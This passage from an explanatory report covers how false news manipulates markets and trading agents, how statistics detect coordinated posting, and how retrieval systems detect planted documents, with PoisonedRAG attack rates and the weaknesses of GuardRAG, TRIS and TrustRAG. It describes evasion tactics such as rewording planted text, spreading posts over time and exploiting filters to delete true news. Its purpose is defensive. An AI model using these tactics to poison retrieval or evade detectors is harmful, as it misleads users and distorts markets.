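| Evidence outside the text | Positions taken beforehand; a price jump followed by a reversal | Pages written to match particular questions; answers that change when the page goes |
| Who can see that evidence | Anyone can see prices; brokers, exchanges and regulators can connect trades to people | The AI operator can see which pages the system retrieved; outsiders see answers and citations |
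| Rules most likely to apply | Market-manipulation law; computer-crime law if someone tampers with an account or device | Fraud law if the aim is to take people's money; otherwise mainly platform policy |

Duration is probably the most useful of these signs early on, because an investigator can judge it without knowing who the attacker is. A lie that the White House can quickly disprove is useless for changing what assistants tell people next month, but three minutes may be enough for someone with a trade ready to place. A page about an obscure product is poorly suited to moving a share price if it has sat unread for weeks.

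Positions taken beforehand are better evidence of intent than a price reversal, but somebody profits from every large move. In April 2025, for example, anyone who had bought shares at the morning's low made a large gain within half an hour. A trade becomes suspicious when it is unusual for that account, or when the account wins repeatedly on the same kind of anomaly but not on other trades. Polymarket's public ledger lets outsiders make this comparison, though it doesn't name the account owners. On an ordinary stock exchange, outsiders can see the price move but generally can't see whose trades caused it.

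The legal position depends on both what the attacker did and what he wanted. According to Wang and Saxena, regulators already apply market-manipulation rules to manipulation through social media. Dai and colleagues note that US law also requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Météo-France's complaint is about interference with a data system, so it does not depend on proof that anybody made a profitable bet. Germain's page, by contrast, cost nobody any money, and Google's spam policy is about the only rule that might cover it.

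### When trading agents are the audience

False news meant to make trading agents trade is an attack on both the model and the market. The attacker has to change a model's output but makes money through the market. Wang and Saxena describe someone who sells a share short, uses false bad news to get agents to sell it, and then buys it back. In their tests, they assume an attacker who has no money to trade with, and who could therefore make agents lose money but could not profit this way. To profit, an attacker would need a position, and his broker would have a record of it.

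The attacker would also need many agents. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a successful injection led an agent to commit about $16,000, so producing $10 million of orders would take about 625 agents that all read the item and traded in the same direction. Billions of dollars of a very large company's shares can change hands in a day, so for now the attack makes more sense against thinly traded shares, where a much smaller sum moves the price. That could change if agents come to manage far more money, particularly if most run on a few models and read the same feeds.

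The evidence in such a case is split between parties who don't normally share information. A broker that lets customers connect agents can see a burst of similar orders within seconds. Each agent's operator can see which headline arrived just before that agent's order, but not that hundreds of other agents placed similar orders. Neither can see the attacker's short position if he holds it at another broker.

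### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Monitoring only prices would have missed the rabies hoax and the false support numbers, since neither needed a price to move. There would have been no text to check at Charles de Gaulle or in the last ten seconds of a Bitcoin contract, so monitoring only text would have missed those attacks.

Mistaking one attack for the other also leads to the wrong response. An operator who mistakes an attack on the market for one on the model will find the false item, delete it and test whether the system's answers have recovered. By then the attacker has his money, and nobody has told the exchange or the regulator, who could have identified him. The reverse mistake takes longer to notice. Someone who expects a market attack may close the case when prices return to normal, or when no price has moved, while the system keeps giving users wrong answers based on a planted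 page.

Wrongly assuming an attack can also misdirect an investigation. If investigators had treated the tariff headline as a plot from the start, they could have spent weeks on innocent traders whose trades happened to be well timed, and paid less attention to how an unconfirmed post reached CNBC's screen.

The operator of a news-reading system usually can't see who traded, so it can't tell on its own whether an attack was aimed at the market or the model. It can record when each item arrived, where it came from and what the system did next. If the recorded times are accurate, a regulator with the trading records can check whether anyone took an unusual position shortly before the item appeared.

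## How can statistics reveal coordinated posting?

The arrival times that an operator records for a regulator can also help show that many posts came from one party. If an investor pays for 200 accounts to post about ACME's product recall, each post may look innocent on its own. A detector therefore has to measure how similar the accounts are and compare that with how similar independent people's accounts would be by chance.

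### From posts to a network of accounts

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method for detecting coordinated posting and shows that several earlier detectors are special cases of it. The analyst first guesses what the controlling party would make similar across accounts. The investor's staff may, for example, give every account the same link or schedule all the posts with one program. The guess matters because a detector that compares links will find nothing in a campaign without them. The record of such behaviour is called a *trace*, and it can come from content (links, hashtags, images), activity (posting times) or identity (names, profile pictures, the dates on which accounts opened). *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) lists the traces that one software toolkit searches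 for: reposts of the same post, identical text, similar text, shared links and replies to the same post.

The analyst drops accounts with too little activity to judge, then connects each remaining account to the traces it left. This gives a *bipartite network*, which has two kinds of node (accounts and traces) and connections only between the two kinds.

Rare traces should count for more than common ones. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times an account used a trace by ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the trace. With 10,000 accounts, a news story that 5,000 of them shared gets a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. A blog post that only five shared gets ln 2,000, or 7.6. Suppose two accounts each shared the news story and one blog post this rare, but not the same blog post. Their cosine similarity, the measure retrieval systems use, is 0.5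 without the weights and 0.008 with them. If they had shared the same blog post, it would be 1 with or without the weights.

The next step is *projection*, in which the analyst sets the traces aside and links accounts directly to each other, with their similarity as the strength of the link. Many pairs of active accounts have something in common, so the analyst deletes the weak links and looks for clusters in what remains. Pacheco and colleagues mostly use connected components, which are sets of accounts joined by chains of links. This method is simple, but a single false link can merge a campaign with a group of innocent accounts.

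### A search for pump-and-dump schemes

In a *pump-and-dump* scheme, fraudsters buy a cheap asset, talk up its price and sell to the people they have persuaded. Pacheco and colleagues looked for such schemes in tweets that 887,239 accounts posted between January 2017 and January 2019, collected with search terms for 25 cryptocurrencies. They guessed that promoters used software to post from many accounts at nearly the same time, so they compared the half-hours in which accounts tweeted. Shorter slots would have made coincidences rarer but produced fewer matches. They dropped accounts with fewer than eight tweets, gave more weight to half-hours in which fewer accounts tweeted, and kept the 0.5% of links between accounts that had the highest similarity.

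Several of the resulting clusters were promoting coins. In one week of December 2017, the prices of Verge, Enjin and DigiByte rose every day, with spikes after large volumes of synchronised tweets. This is weak evidence that the tweets moved the prices, because the tweets commented on prices that were already moving and cryptocurrencies in general were booming that month. Pacheco and colleagues also warn that it is hard to trace a price change to one cause. Other dense clusters were spam or advertising, which was coordinated but unrelated to pumping a coin.

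The 0.5% cut-off always keeps some links, so it would mark some as "suspicious" even in a population where nobody coordinated. Pacheco and colleagues relied on manual inspection to catch such errors and left a formal statistical test to future work.

### How much likeness chance produces

A *null model* is a calculation of how much similarity or synchrony independent users would show by chance. The analyst keeps only the links between accounts that are stronger than chance would explain.

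Suppose 10,000 accounts each post at random in about 20 of a day's 1,440 minutes. Each minute in which one account posts has a 20/1,440 chance of being one in which a given other account also posts, so a pair shares 20 × 20 / 1,440, or about 0.28, minutes on average. About one pair in 5,000 shares four or more minutes by chance. Since 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, a threshold of four shared minutes would flag about 10,000 innocent pairs, while a threshold of eight would flag about 0.03 on average.

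Now suppose everyone posts within the same four hours, as people who follow one stock exchange might. There are only 240 minutes to choose from, so chance gives a pair 1.67 shared minutes on average. The threshold of eight now flags about 17,000 innocent pairs. (These counts use the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for rare coincidences. If every account posted in exactly 20 different minutes instead of 20 on average, the 17,000 would fall to about 1,800, so even small details of a null model matter when the analyst is looking for extreme pairs.)

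Testing 50 million pairs creates a problem of *multiple comparisons*, because with enough tests, some very unlikely results will occur by chance. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For the chance of even one false link to be at most 5%, each pair must pass a test that an innocent pair would pass only once in a billion times. In the all-day example, eight is the lowest threshold that meets this standard.

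A rule this strict will miss cautious campaigns. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the share of kept links that are false to a chosen limit, q. It uses each pair's *p-value*, the probability under the null model of a similarity at least as high as the one observed. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kq/m, and keeps the k links with the smallest p-values. With q = 5% and 1,000 links kept, about 50 or fewer should be false on average. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or related in certain benign ways, but tests of pairs that share an account may not meet this condition.

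Neither correction helps if the null model is wrong. If every account posted within the same four hours but an analyst assumed they posted throughout the day, the analyst would apply Bonferroni correctly, choose a threshold of eight, and still accuse thousands of innocent pairs.

Much of the recent work is therefore about better null models. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) describes one that preserves each account's daily rhythm, so that two people don't seem coordinated just because they are both active at nine. Under this model, people who react to the same new post still look more coordinated than they are. To correct for this, another model in the study redraws an account's action times on an item from the times at which all accounts acted on that item. A burst of reactions to a viral post then counts as normal. However, this could hide a campaign that supplies most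 of the activity on an item. If the investor's 200 accounts are nearly the only ones posting a certain link about the recall, their burst also counts as normal for that link.

Tests for coordination need to consider how much accounts post as well as when. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) calculates how similar two unconnected accounts would be, given how often each used items such as hashtags. For equally active pairs, the median expected similarity rises from about 0.2 at ten uses to above 0.9 at 500, because very active accounts use most of the popular items. In data from an information operation in Cuba, two pairs of accounts had comparable hashtag similarity, but the null model pointed to coordination for the less active pair. A fixed similarity cut-off would have treated both pairs alike, and such cut-offs tend to pick out the most active users.

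### Bursts of talk about small companies

A detector can also look for unusual content first and then examine the accounts that posted it. In *Cashtag piggybacking*, Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018) collected about 9 million tweets from May to September 2017 that mentioned shares by *cashtag*, a dollar sign followed by the share's ticker symbol, such as $AAPL for Apple. They counted tweets per hour for each of 6,689 shares and flagged any hour whose count exceeded the share's mean by more than ten standard deviations. This simple form of change detection found 1,926 peaks.

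On average, 60% of the tweets in a peak were retweets, compared with 23% in the whole collection. The peak tweets also named many more companies each, typically a few giants beside many tiny companies from the lightly regulated over-the-counter market. The companies mostly had no industry in common. Cresci and colleagues concluded that the tiny companies were "piggybacking" on the popularity of the large ones.

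To test whether the mixtures were unusual, they drew 10,000 random groups of companies for each group size and measured how widely market values varied within each group. The real tweets mixed large and small companies more than the random groups did. This null model probably exaggerates how unusual the tweets were. About three quarters of the companies on the list traded over the counter, so a random group would seldom include a company the size of Apple, whereas ordinary people often tweet about Apple. Drawing companies in proportion to how often ordinary tweets mention them would have been a fairer test.

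The evidence about the accounts is stronger. Cresci and colleagues ran a detector on the 25,957 accounts behind the 100 largest peaks. The detector, which compares whole sequences of actions across accounts, classified 71% of them as bots (automated accounts). Twitter later suspended 37% of the 25,957 accounts. By my arithmetic, it suspended 48% of those the detector had classified as bots, but only 8% of the others.

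The study did not measure whether any of the promoted shares rose. Its findings still matter for programs that read tweets, because earlier researchers had proposed buying or selling a share when the volume of tweets about it peaks. A program following this rule in 2017 would often have been reacting to mass retweets.

### Dense blocks of reviews

Fake reviews leave a different pattern. A firm that sells them has many customers but controls a limited number of accounts, so it reuses the accounts. In the bipartite network of accounts and products, this produces a block in which an unusually large share of the possible reviews exist.

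Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, search for such blocks by giving every set S of accounts and products a score:

g(S) = (total weight of the reviews inside S) / (number of accounts and products in S)

The algorithm starts with the whole network. It repeatedly removes the account or product whose removal reduces the total weight least, until nothing is left, and then returns the set that had the highest score. Trying every possible set would take far too long, but Hooi and colleagues prove that this shortcut always finds a set with at least half the best possible score.

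Suppose ten fake accounts have each reviewed the same ten products. If every review has a weight of 1, FRAUDAR's score for this block is 100 reviews divided by 20 accounts and products, or 5. If the whole site has 10,000 accounts, 2,000 products and 30,000 reviews, it scores 2.5, so the block stands out. Suppose each fake account then tries to look normal by reviewing 50 bestsellers. The share of its reviews that go to the original ten products falls from 100% to 17%, which would affect a detector that measures this share. FRAUDAR's score for the block is still 5, because the extra reviews lie outside it. In practice, the algorithm also gives less weight to reviews of popular products, so that crowds of honest buyers around a bestseller don't look like fraud. This weight depends only on how many reviews a product has, so the fake accounts can't reduce it for the ten products by reviewing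 other things.

Hooi and colleagues tested their algorithm, FRAUDAR, by planting 200 fake accounts and 200 products in a sample of Amazon reviews. Once the fake accounts had made at least 4% of the reviews they could have made of those products, FRAUDAR's F-measure (an average of precision and detection rate that is high only if both are) exceeded 0.95, with or without attempts at disguise. On a Twitter network of 41.7 million users, it found 4,031 accounts that had made 68% of the possible connections to a set of 4,313 others. People who did not know which accounts the algorithm had flagged judged 57% of a sample of these followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended. The figure was 25% for accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12% for random ones.

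A fraudster can evade dense-block detection by using each account less. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, in which 3 million fake accounts followed only 20 targets. No account could have more than 20 fraudulent connections, so the block's unweighted score had to be below 20, compared with about 1,400 for the Twitter block. The same limit applies to the attack on ACME. If 200 accounts each write one post about one company, the score can't reach 1. Dense-block detection is therefore better at catching a business that reuses its accounts for many customers than at catching accounts bought for a single job, which it does poorly.

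If the same accounts are reused for other campaigns, a detector can connect them over time. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) looks for accounts that are repeatedly present when an item's ratings shift away from their normal distribution. Even honest ratings never match that distribution exactly in a small sample, and because a distance can't be negative, these differences add up to false evidence of manipulation. The method removes this effect by subtracting the average distance expected from honest samples of the same size.

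In one simulated setting, the method still failed badly, with an AUC of 0.103. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here, the method gave the genuine account the higher score about nine times in ten.

Detection must also be fast. *Dupin* (2025), which describes fraud detection at the Southeast Asian delivery and payments company Grab, notes that businesses need results within seconds from networks with billions of connections. A sentiment feed that supplies trading programs would have a similar deadline, since a false story can do damage in minutes.

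### Fans, activists and bots

None of these methods can show whether a group is deceiving anyone. Fans promoting a pop group's single and campaigners who agree on a hashtag also coordinate their posts. Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags around the 2018 US midterm elections. On the day they illustrate, the largest cluster was 404 accounts belonging to people who used an app that tweeted at President Trump about gun control whenever someone died from gun violence.

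It isn't obvious how a sentiment score should count those 404 accounts. Counting them once ignores hundreds of people who presumably signed up because they agreed, while counting them 404 times treats one author's wording as 404 separate reactions to the news. A detector can't settle this, because the right count depends on whether the operator wants to know how many people hold a view or how many reached it independently.

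Coordinated groups also often spread accurate material. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) examined 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same coordinated group had retweeted, and classed 12 of them, about 6%, as misleading. All 12 came from three groups, but this may partly reflect the groups' size rather than a tendency to specialise in falsehood. The largest group had supplied 86 of the 191 posts, so chance alone would have given it an average of 5.4 of the 12 misleading ones, and it had six. The study accounts for group size by repeatedly reshuffling the "misleading" labels among the posts while keeping each post in its group.

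Bot detection doesn't reliably identify coordinated posting, because paid people can run a campaign by hand and a harmless weather account can be fully automatic. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could check, most of the coordinated accounts had bot-detection scores typical of humans.

Bot detectors that judge one account at a time also make many errors. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 of Botometer, then the most popular such tool among social scientists. Their 4,134 test accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, who were known to be human, and openly labelled bots. They reweighted the results to represent a population with 15% bots. At a cut-off that earlier researchers had used, Botometer missed about 80% of the bots, and only 59% of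 the accounts it flagged were bots. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, 24% of the flagged accounts were bots.

These figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the humans, who greatly outnumbered the bots. The scores were also unstable, with 27% of one set of bots crossing the cut-off at least once over three months. Botometer's makers released an improved version soon afterwards, and these exact figures are weak evidence about newer tools. An operator would still need to measure precision on its own feed, in its own languages, before using any such score to remove posts.

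### Testing against known campaigns

Researchers rarely know for certain who took part in a real campaign, so they usually test detectors against a list of accounts that the platform has suspended. The list is incomplete and favours detectors that find the same kinds of accounts the platform already finds. Many of the Twitter accounts that FRAUDAR flagged had openly advertised services for buying followers, yet Twitter had left them up for seven years. Scoring FRAUDAR against suspensions would have counted those correct detections as errors. Suspensions also don't show who worked with whom, which is what a coordination detector tries to find out.

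*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language coordination in Japanese-language X, identified 734,173 accounts as coordinated, and X had suspended 96.79% of them. This agreement is good evidence that the detected accounts were a problem, but it can make detection look better than it is because it doesn't account for subtler accounts that both X and the researchers missed. The suspended accounts were newer and posted on more rigid schedules than the roughly 23,600 that X had not suspended, which could be innocent users or better-run fakes.

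A more informative test uses campaigns the researchers create themselves. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added invented channels to real messages from up to 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, during the wars in Gaza and Iran. The campaigns existed only in the data files, and their claims were fictional. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed the campaign's claim. The table gives the AUC of five detectors when the campaign left the trace each one looks for, and when it avoided or weakened that trace.

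| Trace | Campaign leaves the trace | Campaign avoids or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect, when channels copy one text | 0.36–0.53, when each channel rewords it |
| Shared links | Perfect, when posts carry the same link | Uninformative, when they carry none |
| Posting in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97, when all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54, when they spread posts over six hours |
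| Similar words | 0.86–0.93, for reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80, for vague claims without such names |
| Similar meaning | 1.00, at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94, at one post a day with vague claims |

The detector for posts with similar meanings compares their embeddings, much like a retrieval system, and can match a Russian post with its English translation. Campaigns that mixed the two languages were therefore no harder to find than others.

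The method was less useful on quiet campaigns than its AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 suggests. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the harder of these campaigns, it had to flag 16.6% of the genuine ones. With about 195 genuine channels and ten fake ones, that means roughly 32 false alarms for eight correct detections.

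The false alarms fell unevenly. At that setting the detector flagged 29% of the channels that collect reports from open sources and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector of similar wording was even more uneven during the war with Iran, flagging 56% of the channels that collect reports from open sources and 62.5% of the Israeli channels, but only 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the figures for them are rough. The cause is still fairly clear, because channels that relay the same agencies resemble each other even without coordinating. Removing flagged sources from a sentiment feed would therefore change whose opinions it measured.

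### When a language model writes every post

An operator with a language model can remove most of the traces in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's table with almost no effort. The model can word every post differently, and leaving out a link or spreading posts over an afternoon was easy even before such models existed. Identical text, once the easiest trace to find, is therefore the first to disappear in a careful campaign.

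Many campaigns do little to hide their coordination. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, where every account is supposed to be a program. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 4,300 identical texts posted by different agents, and 301 groups of agents whose names differed only by a number. Agents under 136 names posted the same command for minting a crypto token 2,411 times. The study also compared posting times in ten-minute windows. In 160 pairs of agents, both agents posted in more than half of the windows in which either did.

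On the same site, four accounts wrote 32.4% of the 405,707 comments in the first period that *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) covers. To test whether one script ran them, the study compared the gaps between their comments on the same post with the gaps that random arrivals would produce. Random arrivals may be too simple a baseline for accounts run by software, because four unrelated agents that each check for new posts every few minutes would also comment close together. A short gap alone therefore doesn't prove that the accounts have the same owner.

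Language models may also leave traces. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that models playing a political character were too consistent, varying little in stance or style between conversations. It suggests that defenders treat this consistency as a warning sign. However, some human partisans are also very consistent, and an operator could ask the model for more variety. Consistency is therefore better suited to comparing suspected accounts that some other trace has already linked.

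Coordinated posting is even harder to detect if honest users also write with language models. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation in which one model wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels, and then added campaigns to it. The detector of similar meaning had been perfect on comparable campaigns in real data, but its AUC in the simulation was only about 0.6. The simulated ordinary channels scored about 40 times higher for coordination than real ones, because they all reacted to the same news in the same model's style. The simulation exaggerates the likely effect on a real platform, where people use different models and instructions. Its campaign accounts also published more cover posts, which made them harder to find. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and an operator who sets a threshold using this year's posts should expect more false alarms if genuine posts become more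 alike.

Some traces are harder to remove because they result from things the campaign has to do. All 200 of the investor's accounts have to write about ACME, however they word it. The investor also has to obtain the accounts. Cresci and colleagues noticed that many of the bots they studied had similar names, profile pictures and joining dates. An operator who wants to avoid this has to prepare accounts long in advance or buy old ones.

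Someone who wants to change a chatbot's answers can easily disguise the timing of posts by spreading them over weeks, but a short seller may not be able to spread them over even six hours. Synchronized posting is therefore a better clue to an attack on a market than to one on a chatbot, provided that the null model accounts for genuine readers, who also rush to post when news breaks.

An operator outside the platform may be unable to use several of these clues. The platform can see when each account opened and often which accounts log in from the same device, but a company that buys posts in bulk may receive little more than the text, a username and a time. Such a company would probably benefit from asking the vendor for stable account identifiers and opening dates before paying for a more sophisticated model of the text.

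## How can a retrieval system detect planted documents?

A question-answering system often has less evidence to work with than a company that buys posts in bulk. Its retriever returns perhaps five or ten documents per question, usually without a record of who wrote them, and the system has a few seconds to decide which ones the model should read. Most detectors therefore use only the documents' text and how the model responds to it.

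Researchers built many of these detectors to stop the attack presented in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then has a language model write several documents that support the answer. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes each of these documents as two parts joined together. One part gets the document retrieved, in the simplest version by repeating the question, and the other states the false answer in the style of an encyclopedia. Five documents per question were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%.

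Later measurements are lower and depend on the model. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted five documents per question and got an ASR of 77% to 87% with Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023, but only 23% to 40% with OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. The ASR also depends on the number of planted documents. In one of Munir and colleagues' tests, it rose from 0% with one document per question to 66% with five. An attacker who relies on this method therefore has to plant a group of documents, which leaves traces that a single document doesn't.

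Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 benchmark supplied the earlier example of edited Wikipedia pages, tested 13 attacks against 7 defences and found that none of the defences gave robust protection. The attacks did well on standard question sets but much worse on expanded versions, so published success rates may overstate the danger where a store holds a lot of text.

### Repeated questions and fluent text

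The check that needs the least computation looks for the user's question in each document. Genuine documents rarely contain the question almost word for word, but the simplest PoisonedRAG documents begin with it. Munir and colleagues compare the question with a document's first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and discard the document if the overlap is too high. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, this check alone reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 4% and took about 8 milliseconds per question.

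The check is also easy to evade. When Munir and colleagues reworded the question inside each planted document, the check removed only about one document per hundred questions. The rewording barely affected retrieval, as the retriever still ranked 4.97 of the 5 planted documents among its top 50, compared with all 5 before.

Another check measures fluency. *Perplexity* is a number that shows how badly a language model predicts a text:

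PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Some attacks add strings of near-random words to make a document easier to retrieve, and these strings have a very high perplexity. False statements written by a language model don't, and Munir and colleagues note that such text is often more fluent than genuine web pages, so a threshold strict enough to catch it would delete many genuine ones first.

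The model's confidence in its answer isn't a reliable guide either, because it can rise even when the documents contradict each other. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. With planted documents in its context, the model gave its answers a higher average probability, and ten repeated answers to the same question varied less.

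Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, used the same model and the same kind of planted document, and concluded that these documents raise the model's uncertainty. His test flags both unusually low and unusually high values, so the disagreement may partly be about interpretation. Until someone resolves it, designers of detectors should not assume that planted documents always move uncertainty in the same direction.

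### Documents that lie too close together

Jiao and colleagues observe that five documents supporting the same false answer to the same question have nearly the same content, so the embeddings lie close together. Their defence, GuardRAG, uses this closeness in three stages.

It first retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five, to bring in more genuine text for comparison. If two documents' embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, it keeps only the one the retriever ranked higher.

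It then groups the remaining documents by how close they are to each other. To set the distance threshold for grouping, it measures how far each document is from its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and takes the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive values. In one test, the question was what a football-statistics body voted goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Five planted documents gave the answer "World's Best Defender", and their nearest neighbours were 0.32 to 0.36 away. For the other five documents, the distances were 0.61 to 0.95. The threshold was halfway between 0.36 and 0.61, or 0.49.

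GuardRAG starts with each document in its own group and merges the closest groups until the average distance between any two is at least the threshold. In this case, it put the five planted documents in one group and left the others separate. If the threshold is above about 0.70, which is 80% of the average distance between genuine documents retrieved for the same question, GuardRAG forms no groups and deletes nothing. Without this limit, it would often group genuine documents that only share a topic.

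Finally, it gives every group of three or more documents a suspicion score:

S = r × ln(n + 1) × 1/σ

The relevance r is the cosine between the question and the group's centre, and n is the number of documents in the group. Their average distance from the centre is σ, so 1/σ is large when the group is compact. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. A group of five with r = 0.9 and σ = 0.2 scores 8.1, while a looser group of three with r = 0.8 and σ = 0.4 scores 2.8. GuardRAG deletes the group with the highest score and gives the remaining documents to the model. In the Schmeichel example, the model then gave the right answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper".

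The score only ranks groups against each other. GuardRAG sets no minimum score for deletion, so it deletes something whenever at least one group has three members, even when there is no attack.

The evidence for the underlying observation is strong for the attacks that Jiao and colleagues tried. They examined three attacks on 100 questions from each of three sets, or 900 cases in total. The planted documents were closer to each other on average than to the genuine ones in 896 cases, and they all fell into one group in 862. The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR) when PoisonedRAG plants five documents per question. HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and MS MARCO pairs questions with web pages that Microsoft collected through its Bing search engine.

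| Question set | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o with GuardRAG | Llama-2-13B, no defence | Llama-2-13B with GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 30% | 8% | 77% | 6% |
| Natural Questions | 40% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| MS MARCO | 23% | 2% | 87% | 8% |

After GuardRAG's filtering, the attack success rate averaged over six models ranged from 0.8% to 16.2%, depending on the attack and the question set. The highest rate came from a version of PoisonedRAG that tunes each document to the retriever. In that test, which used MS MARCO, GuardRAG removed only 87% of the planted documents. Across these tests, it also removed up to 10% of the genuine documents.

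Having more planted documents makes detection easier for GuardRAG but overwhelms defences that weigh documents against each other, such as ReliabilityRAG. When the number of planted documents per question rose from three to five on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 16% to 46% against ReliabilityRAG and from 6% to 8% against GuardRAG.

Some of the remaining "successes" may not have misled anyone. Jiao and colleagues count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the output. In one test, 13% of GPT-5's outputs contained the false answer and 99% contained the correct one, so at least 12% contained both. Some of these outputs may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it.

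### When honest reports agree

GuardRAG never deletes a group of fewer than three documents, so it doesn't stop one or two planted documents that differ from the rest. Lowering the minimum would make it delete many more genuine documents, since two genuine documents on a narrow question are often alike.

Even with a minimum of three, the method has trouble with news. If ACME's finance chief really resigns, dozens of outlets will rewrite the company's announcement. Their reports will be numerous, similar and relevant to a question about the resignation, all of which raises the suspicion score. GuardRAG could easily delete them and leave older pages that still name the departed executive. An attacker who knew this could plant one or two false denials and let the filter remove the true reports.

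Jiao and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem, without any attack, by adding reworded versions of correct documents. GuardRAG then removed 35.6% of the genuine documents, compared with 11.4% when nothing was added, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. Near-identical copies did not cause this harm, because the first stage removes them before they can form a group. But news outlets usually rewrite a story instead of copying it exactly.

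Question sets of this kind can hide the damage, because a model can often answer without the documents. One question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted documents placed it in Montgomery County and four genuine ones in Lehigh County. GuardRAG put all nine in one group because they were so similar, then deleted the group, leaving the model with an apartment listing. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from its training data, so the test marked it correct even though the filter had deleted all the evidence for that answer.

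*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG, another clustering defence, which removes unusually tight groups of documents and documents that conflict with what the model already knows. One of the paper's question sets, NeoQA, tests questions that a model can't answer from memory. It uses fictional content that its makers release in encrypted form to keep it out of training data. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the documents retrieved for NeoQA, and the share of correct answers fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. The model scored 3.3% with no documents.

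On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed only 13% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. The model could answer 37.2% of those questions without any documents, which also limited how far accuracy could fall. Jung and colleagues varied how tight a group must be before TrustRAG removes it, but accuracy on NeoQA never exceeded 12.6%.

A question about this morning's news is more like one from NeoQA than one from HotpotQA, since no model can have learned the answer in training. GuardRAG might lose less than TrustRAG on such questions, because it deletes at most one group and doesn't use the model's prior knowledge. But Jiao and colleagues tested it only on the three older sets, so their results don't show whether it would.

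### Keeping the majority and consulting the model's memory

TRIS, a defence by Munir and colleagues, takes the opposite approach to GuardRAG. It retrieves 50 documents, sorts them into three clusters with a second encoder, and keeps only the largest cluster. Five planted documents are a small minority, so they usually fall outside that cluster. This filter and the check for repeated questions together reduced the ASR from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO.

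The approach depends on retrieving many documents. With only five, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Munir and colleagues attribute this to clustering being unstable on so few documents, but it probably also contributed that planted documents would then make up most or all of what the system retrieved.

TRIS discards many genuine documents along with the planted ones. When the planted documents contained reworded questions, the reported figures for Natural Questions imply that TRIS removed about half of the planted documents and about a third of the genuine ones. The attack success rate fell only from 45% to 32%.

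In an optional third check, a language model answers the question from memory alone, then judges each retrieved document separately and rejects those that strongly contradict its answer. Judging documents one at a time keeps the model from being swayed by five documents that repeat the same claim. The check reduced the attack success rate on reworded attacks from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

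Munir and colleagues also tried the memory check on ten questions about events after the model's training data ended. It rejected nothing, because the model had no answer of its own to compare with. That is better than rejecting true news for being new, but it means that a memory check cannot protect a system on the subjects for which the system most needs live input.

Munir and colleagues report that using a second encoder, the idea behind the clustering step, made no measurable difference compared with using the retriever's own. They also could not distinguish the two defences on 30 questions once they had switched on TrustRAG's memory check.

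### Signals from inside the model

An operator who runs the model on its own machines can observe more than the text. As a language model writes each token, it gives the earlier tokens weights, called *attention*, that determine how much each contributes. Ren and colleagues add up the attention that each document's tokens receive while the model writes its answer, divide by the document's length, and convert the results to shares w₁, …, w_K that sum to 1. They then compute the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly the model spreads its attention:

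H = −Σ wₖ ln wₖ

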